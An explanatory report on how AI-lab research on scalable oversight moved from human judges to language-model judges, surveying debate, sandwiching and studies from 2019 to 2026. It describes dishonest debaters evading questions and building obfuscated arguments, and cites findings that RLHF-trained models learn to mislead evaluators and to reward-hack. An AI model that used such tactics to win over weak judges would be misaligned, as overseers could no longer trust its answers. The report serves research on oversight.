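# Why social science at AI labs drifted away from scalable oversight experiments

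## The 2019 call for human experiments in AI alignment

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into ways to supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight. Many of its methods end with a person deciding which answer to accept. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, pointed out that nobody knew how good people would be at this. They asked psychologists, economists and other researchers experienced in studying people to help find out by experiment. Few social scientists at AI labs went on to run such experiments, and much of the later work used a language model in place of the human judge.

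### Learning from human feedback

Irving and Askell call an AI system aligned if it reliably does what people want. Programmers cannot simply write down what people want, as Askell illustrated in a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference in London with the rule "do not harm someone needlessly". People can easily see that pushing someone over during a handshake breaks the rule, and that pushing someone out of the way of a car does not. A formal system would have to recognise harm and then have an account of when it is justified.

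Researchers therefore train the system with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people which of the system's outputs are better, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF works because people can often judge things they could not do themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) gave the example of a robot doing a backflip.

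Feedback of this kind stops working when the task is too hard for the judge to evaluate. Askell gave the example of a large set of industrial robots at work, and said she would find it extremely difficult to tell whether they were doing a good job overall. A judge may also approve an answer because its flaw is too subtle to notice, and the reward model learns to approve it too. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that RLHF will then train models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. Experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) give some evidence of this. Models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the experimenters instead rewarded only correct answers and working programs, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even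 fell.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that AI systems should help with the judging. In debate, two AI agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so the agents can be trained by playing against each other, much as developers have trained programs to play Go.

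Irving and Askell explained the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Red answers Alaska and Blue answers Bali. Red then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of this, and Red seems to be winning until Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has no answer, and Bali wins. In another possible version of the debate, Red objects that Bali is far too hot, Blue answers that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Red says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue replies that it is January.

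Neither exchange covers everything relevant to the choice. The possible points and counterpoints form a tree much too large to show to anyone, but a debate follows one path down it, and the judge only has to understand that path. If both debaters are strong, each picks the arguments most likely to win, so the path they take is evidence of how the other paths would have ended.

The 2018 paper made this more precise with an analogy from complexity theory. It replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question q. If one agent proposes an answer x and H checks it, the system can settle questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) holds", the class called NP. If an opponent can give any reply y, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) holds", which includes harder questions.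 If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the class is PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length.

A weak judge can settle a hard question, such as how many primes lie below some enormous number. Suppose Alice gives a count for the whole range and another for its lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the two halves must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then divides that half again, and they continue until they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that number.

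Irving and colleagues said these arguments were only analogies. In the mathematical version, the judge makes no errors and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving returned to the second assumption in slides from April 2019, *Safety at OpenAI*, with an example in which Alice argues that there are no black swans because Bob could otherwise have found one. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence if he is a strong searcher but very little evidence if he is a weak one, so the judge cannot weigh the argument without knowing how able Bob is.

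Debate with human judges depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and Askell thought debate might amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A biased judge who was willing to adjust when a debater exposed the bias would reach better verdicts than they could alone. A judge who enjoyed having the bias confirmed would reach worse ones, and training would then produce debaters skilled at confirming it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they did not know which side people fall on. In his slides, Irving placed humans close to the threshold, which he described as mostly an educated guess.

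### People in place of AI debaters

No AI system in 2019 could hold a serious debate in natural language, so instead of waiting for one, Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters. Two people would argue and a third would judge, in a social science experiment that required no machine learning. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, except that the participants would know the debaters were people.

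The experiment was meant to answer the question "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" In debates between people picked at random, honesty might win only because most people lie badly, and the liars might improve with practice. To find the winning strategy, researchers would have to train the debaters, let them practise against one another and keep those who won most often. Only then could they draw conclusions about the judge.

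Their model for the research was Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, which had found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals, that they stay better for years, and that training helps. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They put seven questions to social science:

1. How well do people judge debates with no selection and no training?
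2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without an independent source of truth?
3. Does someone who judges well in one subject also judge well in others?
4. Which kinds of training or practice make people better judges?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer well, and does the phrasing matter?
6. Do limits on the debaters, such as a rule that they keep to calm factual statements, make debates easier to judge?
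7. Do teams judge better than individuals?

A bad answer to the third question would do the most damage. Developers want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody knows, but they can test judges only on questions with known answers. If judging skill did not carry over to questions without known answers, good test results would be no reason to trust debate in practice.

The same difficulty shaped the choice of tasks. The experimenters must know the true answer to measure accuracy. The false answer must be plausible, or the honest debater wins for uninteresting reasons. The debaters must know more than the judge, or the judge would not need them. A full proof of the right answer must not fit inside the debate, because a debater could then recite it. The judge needs some facts to check, since two people who saw a coin land cannot usefully debate the result before someone who did not. The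 debate should hide signs of lying that an AI would not show, such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to invent a story. There must also be enough questions, judges and debaters for statistical significance. Irving and Askell also wanted some tasks to involve known human biases, and wanted tasks to resemble real uses.

A debate between two experts before a lay judge meets most of these conditions. The experts agree on the answer in advance, and then one of them argues against it. Questions of value are harder because few have an agreed answer, but Irving described one approach on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). If two résumés differ only in whether the name sounds white or black, the name should make no difference, even if nobody knows whether the applicant deserves an interview. If a debater wins by playing on the name, the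 method has failed.

An experiment also needs a baseline to compare debate with. Michael and colleagues later used consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. In sandwiching, a design Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts use a model to try to approach the performance of experts, whose answers are used only for scoring. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) put this design into practice.

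### Scale and hiring

Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning an artificial general intelligence might one day take thousands to tens of thousands of people, in millions to tens of millions of short interactions. By artificial general intelligence they meant a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The figures were for the data needed to align such a system, not for the proposed experiments. In London, Askell had reached the same order of magnitude by comparison with other systems, such as AlphaGo Zero, which played nearly five million games of Go during its training. She wanted the data to come from a pool of judges whom researchers had tested and trained, not from anonymous crowds, and the experiments would show how large the pool could be before its quality fell. Social scientists would thus have had work selecting, training and checking judges well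 after the first studies.

OpenAI published a short announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), on 19 February 2019, the day the paper appeared. The company was starting this research and hiring full-time social science researchers for it. Several of its staff had helped to organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and were still meeting the people involved. Irving said in the interview, published in March, that no one on the project had experience running human experiments of this kind; OpenAI's own trials had been informal. His April slides still listed social scientists as people the company was actively trying to hire.

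Irving and Askell invited researchers from experimental and social psychology, cognitive science, economics and political science, and named neuroscience and law as neighbouring fields. In practice, the invitation was narrower. In London, Askell had asked for experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists and behavioural economists who could design a study and analyse the data. One social scientist who replied in a LessWrong discussion, *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, thought the agenda looked much more like cognitive science, because it treated values as something to draw out of individuals and left aside the culture in which people form them. That is a fair description, since an anthropologist or a sociologist would have found little in the seven questions to work on.

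### What the authors expected to go wrong

Irving and Askell worried most that an experiment would make a method look successful when it did not work. Several of their other concerns could lead to this error. Their task requirements conflict because experts who know enough to argue about an interesting subject may be poor liars, which would let honest debaters win too easily. Good debaters are also expensive. The experimenters want to know how well the judge does when the debaters play as well as possible, so they must train the debaters before measuring anything, and changing the task may mean retraining them or finding new ones.

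Another worry was that the algorithms of the future might look nothing like debate. Irving and Askell answered that what researchers learned about people would partly carry over, because people would stay the same. They had less to say about whether a result from three people in a room would hold when two advanced AI systems did the arguing, and they admitted that this was hard for any experiment to show. They hoped most for relative results, since researchers might show that one form of debate was more reliable than another even if nobody could show that either was reliable. A second commenter on LessWrong doubted even this, because advanced AI systems will have strengths and weaknesses unlike those of people, and the best format for human debaters may not be the best for machines. This is a strong objection to ranking formats by human trials, but a weaker one to the questions about judges,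 since the judge is human in either case.

Irving and Askell were more confident that a negative result would be useful, because if a method failed with people, researchers would find out early enough to change course. They thought a negative result might even be more useful than a positive one, because it would be easier to believe.

### Where models were to replace people

Irving and Askell meant the all-human experiments to be temporary. They expected the human and machine-learning research to merge as AI systems advanced, and wanted to use the years before then as a head start. A listener in London asked Askell whether she was faking the AI, and she agreed that she was, because the language models she needed did not exist yet. Irving said in the interview that researchers could later check whether debate worked with two machine debaters and a human judge, so a lab that replaced its human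 debaters with language models a few years later was following the plan.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already noted in *AI safety via debate* that human time is expensive, and that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates. They assumed that judging is easier than debating, so this model would not need to be as capable as the debaters. Their one completed experiment used an image classifier as the judge, and their list of future work included more machine-only games that imitate some property of human judges. OpenAI's blog post on the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), called these machine judges metaphorical stand-ins and said the eventual aim was to use human judges or models trained on a sparse set of human judgements.

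The programme included models as judges from 2018, but these were to learn from human verdicts. Irving and colleagues proposed showing the same debate to the model and to people to measure how closely their verdicts matched. Using a language model as a judge with no human verdicts to train it on or compare it with leaves out that step, and measuring its accuracy does not answer any of the seven questions, which are all about people.

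## What counts as drift, and what the published record shows

People who say that social science at AI labs drifted away from scalable oversight may mean that language models took over the role of judge in experiments, that the labs ran few experiments with human judges, or that social scientists at the labs worked on other subjects. Each of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

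### Three claims and their evidence

The claim about staff concerns researchers trained in designing studies of people, such as psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists and political scientists. The evidence for it comes from job adverts, team pages and publications. The claim holds for a lab if its psychologists and economists published mainly on users, employment or policy, and fails if several of them spent years testing human judges. The word "drift" also suggests that these researchers once worked on oversight and then left it. Economists whom a lab hired to study employment from the start did not drift, even though they work on other subjects.

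The claim about experiments is that AI labs run few studies in which people act as judges and researchers compare their verdicts with known answers. RLHF relies heavily on human judgment but does not count, because there is usually no known answer to check it against. "Few" needs a comparison, which could be the 2019 plan, the labs' other work on oversight, or the output of universities. Finding many published studies would refute the claim, but finding few would only support it, because labs may run studies they never publish.

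The replacement claim is that models took over from human judges in oversight papers. The best evidence would be researchers who studied a question with human judges and later studied the same question with a model as judge. A paper that uses both is weaker evidence, because the model may supplement the human judges without replacing them.

In some papers the model judge is not a substitute for a person. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model gives the verdicts that people give in RLHF. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as its judge, because they expect developers to use older models to oversee the training of newer ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, treated debate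 mainly as a way to produce training rewards and only secondarily as an aid to people. Papers like these draw the field's attention away from human judges, but they are poor evidence that models replaced human judges, because they address a different question from Irving and Askell's.

### The 2019 call was narrower than its title

Testing the claim about staff requires knowing what Irving and Askell asked for. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* described a narrow job, designing and running all-human debate experiments, but many readers in the AI safety community took its broad title as an invitation to social scientists of every kind.

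The work was also of a different kind from most social science. Irving and Askell pointed out that social scientists usually want results that hold in everyday life, so they worry when a laboratory differs from it. Alignment researchers want the best judgments they can get, so they are free to train the judges, drop those who still give poor data, and give up on kinds of question that people answer badly. Irving and Askell called this engineering rather than science, although researchers still needed science to find out whether the interventions worked. A psychologist who entered the field to learn how people ordinarily think could reasonably see this as a different job.

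The broad reading has some support in the text. Irving and Askell said that most of their seven questions applied to any method that learns from human judgment. They also said that aligning an artificial general intelligence could require many social science researchers, but this was a forecast about a later stage.

The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same lab. A lab that employs a dozen economists to measure how AI changes employment has answered the call on the broad reading but not on the narrow one. The narrow reading fits the text better, and it means far fewer people could have drifted. It also makes the record somewhat less disappointing, because a lab that hired one or two experimental psychologists would have come close to what the paper asked for in the short run. But misreading cannot explain a shortage of human-judge experiments, since the paper calls for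 those experiments even on the narrow reading.

### Studies from 2019 to 2026

The studies in the table below are a sample. The papers posted since June 2025 came from four searches of a preprint server, and the earlier ones came from the related-work sections of those papers. This search favours debate over other methods, favours work that later researchers cited, and misses anything a lab did not publish.

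It also misses related research under other names. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, on how well people perform in combination with AI. Researchers in that field have studied at length people's tendency to trust machines too much, but Recchia and colleagues found that scalable oversight researchers rarely have.

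The earliest published experiments were small. By February 2019 OpenAI staff had built a website where two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. They had also held a few expert debates on theoretical computer science, which Irving and Askell presented as examples rather than data. Ought, an independent AI safety organisation, had teams of people break hard questions into easier ones and combine the answers. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a fuller set of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2020.

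In 2022, Parrish and colleagues at New York University ran two studies in which people argued about reading-comprehension questions and other people judged. Michael and colleagues, also at New York University, had people judge debates in 2023. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran their sandwiching study in 2022. That same year, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI gave human evaluators a model's critiques of summaries, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did something similar for code. Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) studied ways to assist human raters with AI and to combine human and AI ratings.

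Model judges first appear in the sample in 2024. Khan and colleagues, a team led from University College London with co-authors at Anthropic, used both people and models as judges. A Google DeepMind study that Kenton also led used only weak language models, and so did Arnesen, Rein and Michael at New York University when they trained models to debate. Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2025) had models oversee other models in four games, one of them debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied people judging claims about COVID-19, then ran a second study with language models, giving some of them personas that matched participants' age, politics and beliefs about the disease.

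The two latest studies come from universities. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed each participant one debate about a detective story. They had used six language models to select manipulated debates likely to sway a judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed debates about little-known scientific and technological developments to both people and models.

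In the table, a dash marks a study for which the later papers describing it give no number of participants.

| Year | Study | Who ran it | Who judged | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Irving and Askell, informal trials | OpenAI | People | – |
| 2019 | Ought | Independent group | People in teams | – |
| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | OpenAI | People | – |
| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues, two studies | New York University | People | – |
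| 2022 | Saunders and colleagues | OpenAI | People with a model's critiques | – |
| 2022 | Bowman and colleagues | Anthropic | People consulting a model | – |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | New York University | People | – |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | University College London, with Anthropic co-authors | People and models | – |
| 2024 | McAleese and colleagues | OpenAI | People with a model's critiques | – |
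| 2024 | Bridgers and colleagues | Google DeepMind | People with AI assistance | – |
| 2024 | Kenton and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Models | 0 |
| 2024 | Arnesen and colleagues | New York University | Models | 0 |
| 2025 | Engels and colleagues | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Models | 0 |
| 2025 | Rahman and colleagues | University-led | People and models | – |
| 2025 | Recchia and colleagues | Modulo Research and others | People | 192 in the first of two studies |
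| 2026 | Elasky and colleagues | Palaestra Research and an independent author | Models | 0 |
| 2026 | Kenton and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Models | 0 |
| 2026 | Liu and colleagues | Brown University | People, on debates that models had screened | 369 |
| 2026 | Carro and colleagues | Universities in Argentina, Italy and elsewhere | People and models | 507 |

### Where human judges remained

All seven entries before 2024 have human judges. Of the twelve from 2024 on, five have only model judges, three have both kinds and four have only people. In June 2025, Rahman and colleagues described standard model judges as "the conventional approach used in previous oversight studies". Model judges quickly became common, but they haven't replaced human judges across the field, since people still judged in more than half of the later studies.

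The term "drift" does fit some researchers. Julian Michael and David Rein worked on both the 2023 study at New York University, which used human judges, and the 2024 study there, which used a model as the judge. The second study had a practical reason for the change, because it trained debaters, and training a debater takes many more verdicts than testing one. The case matters because the university had no AI product to sell.

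Labs and universities each have eight entries, and people judged in six of each, but their roles differed. In the lab-led studies after 2020, people worked with a model's help by consulting it, reading its critiques or combining their ratings with its own. No lab was involved in the experiments after 2020 in which people judged debates, except for the study by Khan and colleagues, which had Anthropic co-authors. So in this sample, the claim that labs ran few human-judge experiments is strongest for debate, the method Irving and Askell had written about, and weaker for oversight in general.

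The four studies with human judges since June 2025 all come from universities or independent groups. Labs may have stopped running such studies, but four searches could easily have missed a lab's study. The sample is better evidence that these experiments continue outside labs. Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, in papers from October 2026, both recruited their judges through Prolific, an online service that finds paid participants.

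Papers list authors' affiliations but seldom their degrees, so the claim about staff is hard to check from this record. The few visible cases do not suggest that studies involving social scientists always use human judges. Noah Goodman, a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford, co-wrote the 2024 Google DeepMind paper in which all the judges were models. The team behind the largest human study in the table included researchers at a neuroscience laboratory in Buenos Aires and at the Paris Brain Institute.

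### Was there a programme to drift from?

OpenAI's 2020 experiments show that the company began the research it had promised in its 2019 announcement, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Anthropic later had a research agenda with a person as the judge. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman called it human-moderated AI-AI debate and credited earlier ideas from Irving, Askell and Barnes, among others. The agenda called for experiments with people but did not depend on hiring social scientists, and university researchers did much to carry it out. The sample contains no evidence of a standing team of social scientists working on oversight at any lab, so "drift" overstates how far the labs had got.

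The closest current equivalent of the 2019 programme is in government, at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute's agenda, *Cognitive Science*, credits Irving and Askell's paper with inspiring its first group of problems, which concern systematic errors by human raters. Irving had joined the institute by 2025. The agenda calls for human participants wherever language models cannot yet carry out an oversight method, which was also the reasoning in 2019. Its research questions include whether confidence ratings, discussion among raters, more time or pooled votes would improve the human judgments that developers use in training.

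The agenda is also good evidence that experiments were scarce. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano proposed a form of cross-examination to stop debaters from winning through ambiguity. Five years later, UK AISI was still looking for someone to replicate its benefit with people, and noted that the recent human experiments had not used it. Prover-estimator debate is a newer design meant to counter obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to be wrong whose flaw neither debater can find. Nobody had yet tested it on people.

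The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million, supports this work along with other research on alignment and control. The institute's alignment team includes a cognitive scientist, Konstantinos Voudouris, who holds a doctorate in psychology. He proposed that juries of people should judge debates in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* Academic interest has also grown, and the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 proceedings include *The cognitive science of AI alignment*.

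The labs stopped before they had settled the matter. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that both the institute's own outline of a safety argument for debate and Anthropic's research agenda treat systematic human error as a weak point of the method.

### Three tests

Six explanations are worth testing against this record. People usually offer five of them: demand for social scientists in product and policy work, the arrival of capable model judges, the cost and noise of human experiments, the appeal of sandwiching, and rewards for publication or company reputation. The sixth, suggested by the record itself, is that the first human experiments may have led researchers to problems they thought they could study better without human subjects.

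Publication dates are the first check on any explanation of the drift, because a cause must come before its effect. These dates are rough, since a paper can appear long after its authors chose the design, but something that happened in 2023 cannot explain a change that was complete by 2021.

The next check is the reasons researchers give. They often justify their choice of judge in their papers, and a reason that several independent teams give deserves weight. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, call human labels expensive. Stated reasons are good evidence of practical causes but poor evidence of embarrassing ones, since few researchers would write that they chose a subject to please an employer or improve its image. If papers don't mention reputation, that is therefore only weak evidence that it played no part.

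This report compares the labs with universities, independent groups and government institutes. A similar change in those places would weaken an explanation based only on causes inside companies, but it wouldn't refute it, because those places have ties to the labs. Carro and colleagues, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as their debater and received free access to Anthropic's models as part of an award. A university team may also copy a lab's methods without sharing the lab's reasons for them.

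Each explanation has to be tested against the specific change it is meant to explain. Demand for economists in policy work could explain what social scientists at labs worked on without explaining why a debate paper used a model judge.

| Explanation | What it could explain | When the change should come | Reason researchers should give | What should happen at universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and policy demand | Social scientists on other subjects | After the lab has products and regulators to deal with | Product or policy needs, in job adverts and papers | No similar change |
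| Capable model judges | Replacement of human judges | Once models can follow a debate | A model is good enough, or is the judge that developers will use | The same change at about the same time |
| Cost, delay and noise | Few experiments; replacement | From the first experiments onwards | Money, time or unclear results | The same change, sooner where money is short |
| Sandwiching | Fewer all-human debates | After Cotra proposed the design in 2021 | Non-experts with a model make a better test | The same change in groups that adopt it, with people still taking part |
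| Publication rewards and reputation | Few experiments; social scientists on more visible subjects | After other work starts to earn more credit | Seldom any | The same change if publication is the cause, none if company reputation is |
| Early results that pointed elsewhere | Few experiments at the lab that got the results | Soon after the 2020 experiments, before model judges | The next problem needs theory or models | Human experiments continue where researchers ask other questions |

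Some of these explanations are hard to tell apart. Whether the labs changed because model judges became capable or because human experiments are expensive, we would expect universities to change too, and a researcher may well give both reasons. But Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already called human time expensive in 2018, and every study in the sample before 2024 used human judges. Cost alone therefore cannot explain why researchers switched when they did, though it may have made them want a substitute from the beginning.

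## The first debate experiments at OpenAI and what they led to

OpenAI began its main debate experiments within months of calling for social scientists. Irving hired Beth Barnes to run them, as he told the podcast host Filan (2022) in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. In the second half of 2019, she worked with Irving, Paul Christiano and Long Ouyang on a team called Reflection-Humans. The findings led Barnes and Christiano away from experiments with people, several years before language-model judges became common.

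In *Writeup*, a report from early 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explained their aim with the example of a physicist whose pay depends on how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist has an incentive to give lazy or wrong answers. If researchers could find rules under which laypeople reliably reward experts for helpful answers, they could use similar rules to train systems that know more than their judges.

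### Free-text debates

In the first design, two debaters who understood a question took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline to beat was judges' accuracy before reading anything. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer, which is close to the consultancy baseline that researchers at New York University used in 2023.

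The team dropped this plan because Mechanical Turk workers rushed through the tasks, even when the team had screened them for ability, and because it seemed that judges might need to question the debaters. The team brought in better judges and let them interact with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

That failure is more informative than the trouble with crowdworkers, because careless judging cannot explain it. In theory, the honest debater wins by directing the judge to the flaw in the other side's argument, but in the real debates the dishonest debater could often avoid this by changing the subject. Barnes and colleagues decided they needed better rules before they collected more verdicts.

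The team also changed its criteria for success. Judges now had to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The experimenters and participants also had to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. The team could check progress against these criteria much faster than it could run statistical comparisons with baselines.

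From then on, the researchers tested mostly among themselves instead of recruiting outside judges and debaters. If a set of rules worked, they tried to break it with more debates, harder questions or a bounty. If it failed, they isolated the cause and added a rule to deal with it. They wanted to end up with rules that withstood the most devious debaters they could find, or with a clear explanation of why debate could not work on some kinds of question. Irving and Askell had described this sort of engineering, but they had also wanted researchers to improve the judges, and nearly all the effort here went into the rules.

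The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team had similar requirements for tasks to Irving and Askell's, but also wanted debaters to understand why an answer was right. They dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed what happened but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily explain why. They also tried giving debaters a text from which the judge saw only short quotations, a form of information asymmetry that university studies later used. They preferred physics because it made judges deal with unfamiliar concepts.

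### Evasion and ambiguity

The first problem was that dishonest debaters evaded questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The opponent did not want to answer, so they pretended not to understand and asked their own question. Other dishonest debaters divided a problem in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

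The team responded with structured debate. The two debaters each write an argument of two to four short claims at the same time, then object to parts of each other's argument. Each round after that is about one disputed objection from the round before. The judge decides who is right about the narrow claim in the last round, and that decides the whole debate.

Structure also made it harder to expose dishonest debaters who switched between meanings of a term. Each round's argument was limited to 250 characters, which is too short to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. One dishonest debater claimed that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. If the honest debater challenged the claim about displacement, the opponent could mean the ice alone, which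 does displace more water as it sinks. If the honest debater challenged the claim about spilling, the opponent could switch to the ice and air together. Either meaning makes one step of the argument false, but it was hard to show the judge this in so little space.

Barnes and colleagues answered this with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the disputed words. Because the copy predates the attack on a particular step, it cannot choose the meaning that best defends that step. The honest debater then attacks the step that a consistent answer makes false, or shows the judge the contradiction if the answers vary. In the complexity analogy, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proposed solutions take exponential time to check.

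Cross-examination relies on copying a debater, which is impossible with people, so the team invented substitutes. In one version, each debater has a teammate who leaves the room and later answers questions after reading only the earlier part of the debate. In another, the debaters replay the debate whenever an answer surprises the other side, which requires some good faith. The team had not tested the version with teammates when it published the rules. Cross-examination was the most promising rule, but it suits language models much better than people, so human debaters were already awkward stand-ins for models.

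By the end of 2020, debaters also had to give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to pursue. Barnes explained why in an April 2021 interview with Filan. When two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson cannot tell which complaint to follow up, but the physicists can. An honest debater can give up the points because the search will end at a real mistake and win them back. This works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

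### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that this condition often fails, because a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument.

The problem already affects debates about counting, like the 2018 example in which Alice miscounts the primes in a range and Bob points to the half where her count is wrong. Bob can do this only if he can count each half himself. In their earlier report, Barnes and colleagues imagined debaters who know the total for a large range but can otherwise count exactly only in small ranges and must estimate the rest. If Alice claims slightly too high a total, she can spread the error over both halves, and Bob has to pick one at random. Her error shrinks each time they divide the range, so by the time they reach one small enough to count, her figure is probably right.

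Barnes and Christiano illustrated the general problem with RSA-2048, an enormous number from cryptography. Mathematicians can quickly prove that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater presents a test showing that it does, with a proof that the test is correct. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

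1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without learning something about the factors that nobody can compute. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must contain a mistake they cannot locate.

If the judge follows either argument down to one small step, the two look almost the same. Every step of the honest proof is correct, and so is almost every step of the dishonest argument, because each of its steps is a claim that some narrow range contains no factor, and nearly all ranges contain none. To tell the arguments apart, the judge would have to check a huge number of steps.

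Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in a proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They worried more about arguments where the difference in difficulty is less obvious, and as far as they could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

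They gave a recipe in formal logic for a debater who has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then supports each claim with two more claims chosen in a similar way. After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

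This removed much of the theoretical promise of debate. The results for PSPACE and NEXP assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof short enough to write out in full and check in polynomial time, using some random numbers. Debate could still help people check arguments too long for them to follow unaided, but those arguments would have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

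Even an attentive, unbiased judge who was expert in logic would not solve the problem, because the transcript would lack the information that separates a sound argument from an obfuscated one. Neither debater has that information. Psychologists could have done little about the core of the problem, which is a limit on what the debaters can compute.

Human judges might learn to recognise obfuscated arguments by their style, but Barnes had not tested this systematically. She told Filan that she and Christiano had made some examples and "eyeballed" them, and that the evidence was "really not very solid". She wanted someone to test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. But she thought that a failure to find the problem in people might prove little, because people do not usually think in the way needed to make such arguments, whereas training could make AI debaters very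 good at it.

### What Barnes and Christiano wanted to study next

Barnes and Christiano wrote that the next problem was "probably better investigated through ML experiments or theoretical research than through human experiments". This is the best direct evidence that early results turned researchers away from human experiments, but the remark is only about how to trust a model that has learned something by generalising from data. They distinguished this from knowing something through step-by-step reasoning, which debate is a way to check. A physicist, for example, may have learned from experience that thinking about energy works better than thinking about forces for some kind of problem, and may have no argument for this that a layperson could check.

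One approach they were considering was "learning the prior", which Barnes later called imitative generalisation. She explained it to Filan using the example of dog pictures. If every husky in the training pictures stands in snow, a model may learn to label any dog in snow a husky. To avoid this, researchers would search for written instructions that let people who know nothing about breeds label the training pictures correctly, and ask those people how plausible the instructions seem. "Look for snow" and "look for a fluffy dog like a wolf" may fit the training pictures equally well, but people would find the second more plausible. They would then label new pictures using the best instructions, and the model would learn from their labels.

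Barnes said that nobody had a version likely to work. Everything a large model knows would fill an impossibly long book of instructions. The hard part was representing this knowledge in a form that a computer can search efficiently and people can understand.

It makes sense to prefer machine-learning experiments for that problem, but the method still relies on people to judge which instructions are plausible, and psychologists could test how well they do this. Barnes and Christiano did not say that theory or machine learning could replace experiments on how well people judge.

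### The turn to theory

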